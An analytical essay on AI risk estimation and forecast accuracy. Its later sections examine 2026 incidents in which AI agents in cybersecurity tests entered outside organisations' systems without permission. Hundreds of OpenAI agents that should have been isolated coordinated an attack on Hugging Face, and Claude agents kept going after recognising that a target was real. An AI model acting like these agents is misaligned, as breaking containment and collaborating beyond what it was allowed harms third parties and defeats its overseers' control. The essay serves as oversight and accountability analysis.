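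Their best argument is that other people can correct a number whose assumptions are written down. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic study of the probability of reactor accidents. The study drew heavy criticism, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But it had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had worried about, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with minor events of this kind. Critics could also dispute each assumption separately. Regulators later set a numerical limit of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation.

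The comparison with nuclear power only partly supports SaferAI. Engineers can collect failure records for pumps and valves, but attackers adapt to new defences, so last year's figures may be wrong now even if they were accurate at the time. Corrections also depend on someone checking the predictions, and SaferAI has not yet compared its models with data on real incidents. Still, a prediction that damage will rise tenfold is much easier to prove wrong than a prediction of "significant" harm.

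SaferAI would like to ask experts to estimate the total risk as well as its parts, and to check one against the other, but has lacked the time and money. In the worked example, suppose combining their estimates of the parts gave $54 million, but the same experts said $500 million when asked for the total directly. They might be exaggerating, or they might be thinking of something the scenario leaves out, which the analysts could ask them about.

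## Have expert judgements and company ratings matched what happened?

SaferAI has not yet compared its damage estimates with real attacks, but other experts have made forecasts about AI whose dates have passed. Most of these forecasts concern test scores, which become known quickly. Company ratings are harder to check because a letter grade doesn't predict a specific outcome. The closest thing to a check so far is a series of incidents in 2026, in which AI agents accessed outside organisations' computer systems without permission.

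### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

The Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Language models scored significantly higher than both groups had expected on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

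The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters. In November and December 2025 it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14 per cent of the problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

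The error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post that the set had only 15. At the time of the survey, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the forecast of 14 per cent amounted to about two. A model that solves 14 per cent of such problems in the long run would still solve at least five out of 15 about one time in twenty, and the more models try, the more likely it is that one of them will do so by luck. The forecast was still wrong, because the question was about the best score.

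A median can also hide a wide range of views. The top quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 per cent by 2030. Across all the panel's questions, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. If the same people are repeatedly right, the institute could give their answers more weight, much as Cooke's model does.

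Some forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results on five benchmarks. The forecasts were about right for RE-Bench (AI research tasks) and FrontierMath (hard mathematics), and fairly close for OSWorld (using a computer) and SWE-bench Verified (fixing software). But they were 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, the security puzzles that SaferAI used in its pilot. Judging by the forecasters' written reasons, some had ignored the existing trend and expected slow progress because the puzzles were hard.

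The large errors were therefore all underestimates of progress, but that does not justify a fixed correction. Adding 20 points to every forecast for 2025 would have made the Cybench forecast right and the other four much too high.

### From a virology test to an epidemic

The same kind of error matters more when a risk estimate depends on it. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. The figure rose to 1.5 per cent when the experts assumed that AI models had several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test.

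Most participants expected AI to match the virologists around 2030 or later, but tests soon showed that it had already reached that level. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to *AI and biological risk*.

Suppose an expert had given a 20 per cent chance that AI would have all the listed abilities in 2028. Their overall risk estimate would be 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.54 per cent. If AI already had those abilities, the same beliefs would imply a risk of 1.5 per cent, almost three times as high. The virology test covers only one of the abilities, so it does not justify the whole increase.

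Nobody can check the 1.5 per cent estimate in the same way. If it were correct and stayed constant, the chance of no such epidemic would remain above 5 per cent for almost 200 years, so a few years without one cannot show whether 0.3 or 1.5 per cent is more accurate. Someone who predicts test scores perfectly could still be wrong about how many people want to cause an epidemic, or whether they could do the laboratory work.

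A trial can test the last of these. Active Site, a research group, ran one to find out whether access to language models helps novices do molecular biology in a laboratory. While it was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* explains that they also stated in advance how different results would change their estimates of biological risk. Their statements show how each of them infers the risk of harm from what novices can do, and prevent them from adjusting that reasoning afterwards, but can't show that the reasoning is right.

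### Agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were in an internal cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. After OpenAI acknowledged its role, Anthropic searched its own test records, and further cases emerged at Google and Meta.

The dates in the table come mainly from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The Google dates come from Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), and the Meta dates come from Pardesi and Dey's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

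| Developer | Event | When it happened | When it became public | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems | January 2026 | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Three models entered the systems of three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google | Gemini entered the systems of three companies | May | 18 September | Google, after a *Wall Street Journal* report |
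| OpenAI | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | 26 May | August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Meta | A model entered another company's systems | Not disclosed | 5 August | Meta |

The attack on Hugging Face is the best documented. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI could redact non-public information. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not investigate the earlier incidents in training,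 so the May date in the table comes only from OpenAI's account.

In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki and several other sites, which OpenAI had chosen not to disclose. By 26 September, the company had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that the company told the state's attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had been transparent with the attorney general's office and that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major developer has identified. The two counts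 may not be comparable if they are based on different definitions of losing control.

### Events that the raters could not have known about

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its Summer 2026 index on 3 June. Anthropic's January incident, at least one of the later three, all three of Google's incidents and the first unauthorised internet access by OpenAI's agents had already happened by then. They became public after the cut-off, so no rating based on the public evidence available at that date could have included them.

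A more detailed company survey would probably not have helped with Anthropic or Google. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, and the two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions either. Google says it detected its cases in July, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*.

In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. An assessor with access to that team, and not only to senior managers, might have found the problem before 3 June.

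The incidents therefore do not show that the panel misread its evidence, but they do raise a question about its ranking. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are the four developers with known incidents, and they are also the top four in the index. If incidents had happened at four of the nine companies at random, there would have been a 1 in 126 chance that those four were the top four.

### Why the best-rated companies had the known incidents

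Part of the explanation is that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all hired Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber skills, and all had incidents in its tests. Semafor reported, before Google's cases became public, that Irregular had left internet access open during tests in which developers deliberately switched off safeguards. The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta are therefore not independent, and the pattern is less surprising than the figure of 1 in 126 suggests.

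In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular describes its customers as the world's top frontier AI labs. A developer that never hires a company like Irregular cannot have an incident in that company's tests. Yet half the index's indicators for Risk Assessment concern outside scrutiny, including external testing before release, so external testing can both raise a developer's grade and expose it to this kind of accident. METR also lists all four developers, along with Amazon, as past partners for pilot risk assessments, but it tested DeepSeek's models without DeepSeek's involvement.

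The number of incidents a company finds also depends on how many tests it runs. Anthropic found three incidents in the 141,006 test runs it first reviewed, or about one in 47,000. A company with the same rate that had carried out only 10,000 runs would have had an 81 per cent chance of finding none.

Irregular's mistake cannot explain all the incidents, because the attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own test. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

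Greater agent capability explains OpenAI's case better than the others. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to a highly capable internal research model, and expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Anthropic says its models used only basic techniques in the three cases it disclosed in July. Less capable agents could plausibly have done the same, so capability alone does not explain why such cases are known only from the leading companies.

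Disclosure also affects which companies appear on the list. If Anthropic had not searched its records, its count might still be zero. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Google saw no need to publish its cases because the model had stopped itself. Irregular has given no total for the incidents in its tests, and The Record notes that the company used terms such as "several" and "a handful". According to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI уведомява*, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that similar incidents had happened before without becoming public. The lack of known cases at xAI, DeepSeek and the other three companies is therefore weak evidence that they had none.

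But some incidents became public through someone other than the developer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on itself before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and journalists revealed Google's cases and the takeover of the wiki.

The index may also miss operational risk, the risk that a company runs its tests and internal systems badly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI overlooked or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the attack. Only one of the index's 37 indicators is specifically about monitoring and controlling AI systems internally. It is one of four in Existential Safety, so a reviewer who weighted those four equally would give it about 4 per cent of the overall score. A company could be careless about containing its agents and still get a good grade for its tests, policies and disclosures.

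The panel did see part of the problem. No company received more than a D+ in Existential Safety, and the index advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before using a model widely inside the company. METR's report in May had identified the problem more closely by warning of small rogue deployments inside these four companies, but it did not compare the companies.

The best-supported explanation for most of what happened at Anthropic, Google and Meta is that they used outside testing heavily and shared a tester. At OpenAI, the agents were unusually persistent, containment was weak, and the company was slow to understand the warnings. These incidents give customers no reason to conclude that xAI or DeepSeek is safer. But a high ranking in the index is not evidence that a company can contain its own agents.

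### Why an incident count would mislead

Someone might still want to rate developers by their number of incidents, which looks more objective than a panel's grades. The result would depend on what counts as one incident:

| What an analyst counts | Anthropic's July disclosure | OpenAI's July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Separate incidents | 3 | 1 |
| Outside organisations entered | 3 | At least 2 |
| Agents or test runs involved | 6 | About 700 |

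Besides Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI's agents entered those of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, according to Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026). Anthropic looks worse on the first two counts, and OpenAI far worse on the third. But the 700 agents influenced one another, so their failures were not independent.

Public databases can add a further error, because anyone who adds up their entries may count the same incident twice. For example, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents covers Anthropic's breaches in two entries: *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) and *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026). The second entry also covers cases at OpenAI and Meta.

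The companies also classify similar events differently. OpenAI describes its agents' actions as misaligned, Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure, and Google says its cases were not misalignment. A count of "misalignment incidents" based on the companies' labels might include only OpenAI's. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* argues that the cases involved distinct kinds of failure and should not be treated as four instances of the same escape. The cases also vary in severity. Some of OpenAI's notices to outside organisations concerned information that was already public, so 100 notices should not be counted as 100 break-ins.

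Even with an agreed definition, the number of known incidents depends on four things:

known incidents = opportunities × chance of a breach per opportunity × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

In an invented example, Company P carries out 100,000 test runs in which an agent could reach an outside system, and one in 10,000 leads to a breach. P detects 90 per cent of its breaches and publishes all of those it detects. Company Q carries out 5,000 such runs, and one in 500 leads to a breach. Q detects a fifth of its breaches and publishes half of those.

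| | Company P | Company Q |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an opportunity | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Actual breaches | 10 | 10 |
| Known breaches | 9 | 1 |
| Actual breaches per 10,000 runs | 1 | 20 |

P appears nine times as bad as Q, although P's agents are one-twentieth as likely to cause a breach in a given run. The owner of a website that either company's agents might attack cares about the actual number of breaches, which is the same for both companies. A customer who wants to know which company's agents behave better needs the actual rate per run.

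Of the four companies, only Anthropic has published a figure that could serve as the denominator of an incident rate. It chose the 141,006 runs because Claude could have obtained internet access in them, which is the right kind of restriction. But the first review missed a set of test sessions, including the one with the January incident. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts, as Muncaster reports in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026). Dividing the four incidents by that number would give a rate about 2,500 times lower than in the first review. The lower rate would not mean that Claude was safer, because the larger number presumably includes many transcripts in which Claude had no opportunity to break into anything.

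A fair denominator would also account for the difficulty of the tasks. OpenAI's test contained 898 tasks, of which its models had never solved 198. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. A developer that sets harder or impossible tasks will therefore tend to have more incidents than one that sets easy tasks, even if their agents are equally inclined to break rules. To compare developers, an outside tester would need to give their agents the same tasks in the same properly sealed environment, with the same safeguards on or off, and search all the records in the same way.

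Until someone does this, an agent's behaviour after it recognises a real target may be more informative than the number of incidents. In all four test runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 entered a real company's systems, it eventually recognised that they were real, but this did not make it stop. A newer internal model stopped when it realised this, and Google says Gemini stopped by itself in all three of its cases. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases, and nobody outside Google appears to have checked Google's account.

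Raters can also compare how quickly companies report what they find. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and published them six days later. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, and it said so the next day, but it said nothing about the wiki until Reuters reported it. Google learned of its cases in July and did not confirm them until 18 September. A rating based on this delay would not penalise companies for testing more, but a company that never searches its records would have no delay to report, so raters would also need to know how many records each company had searched. According to Muncaster, OpenAI says that no clear standard exists for reporting such incidents, which leaves each company to decide when to start counting the delay.
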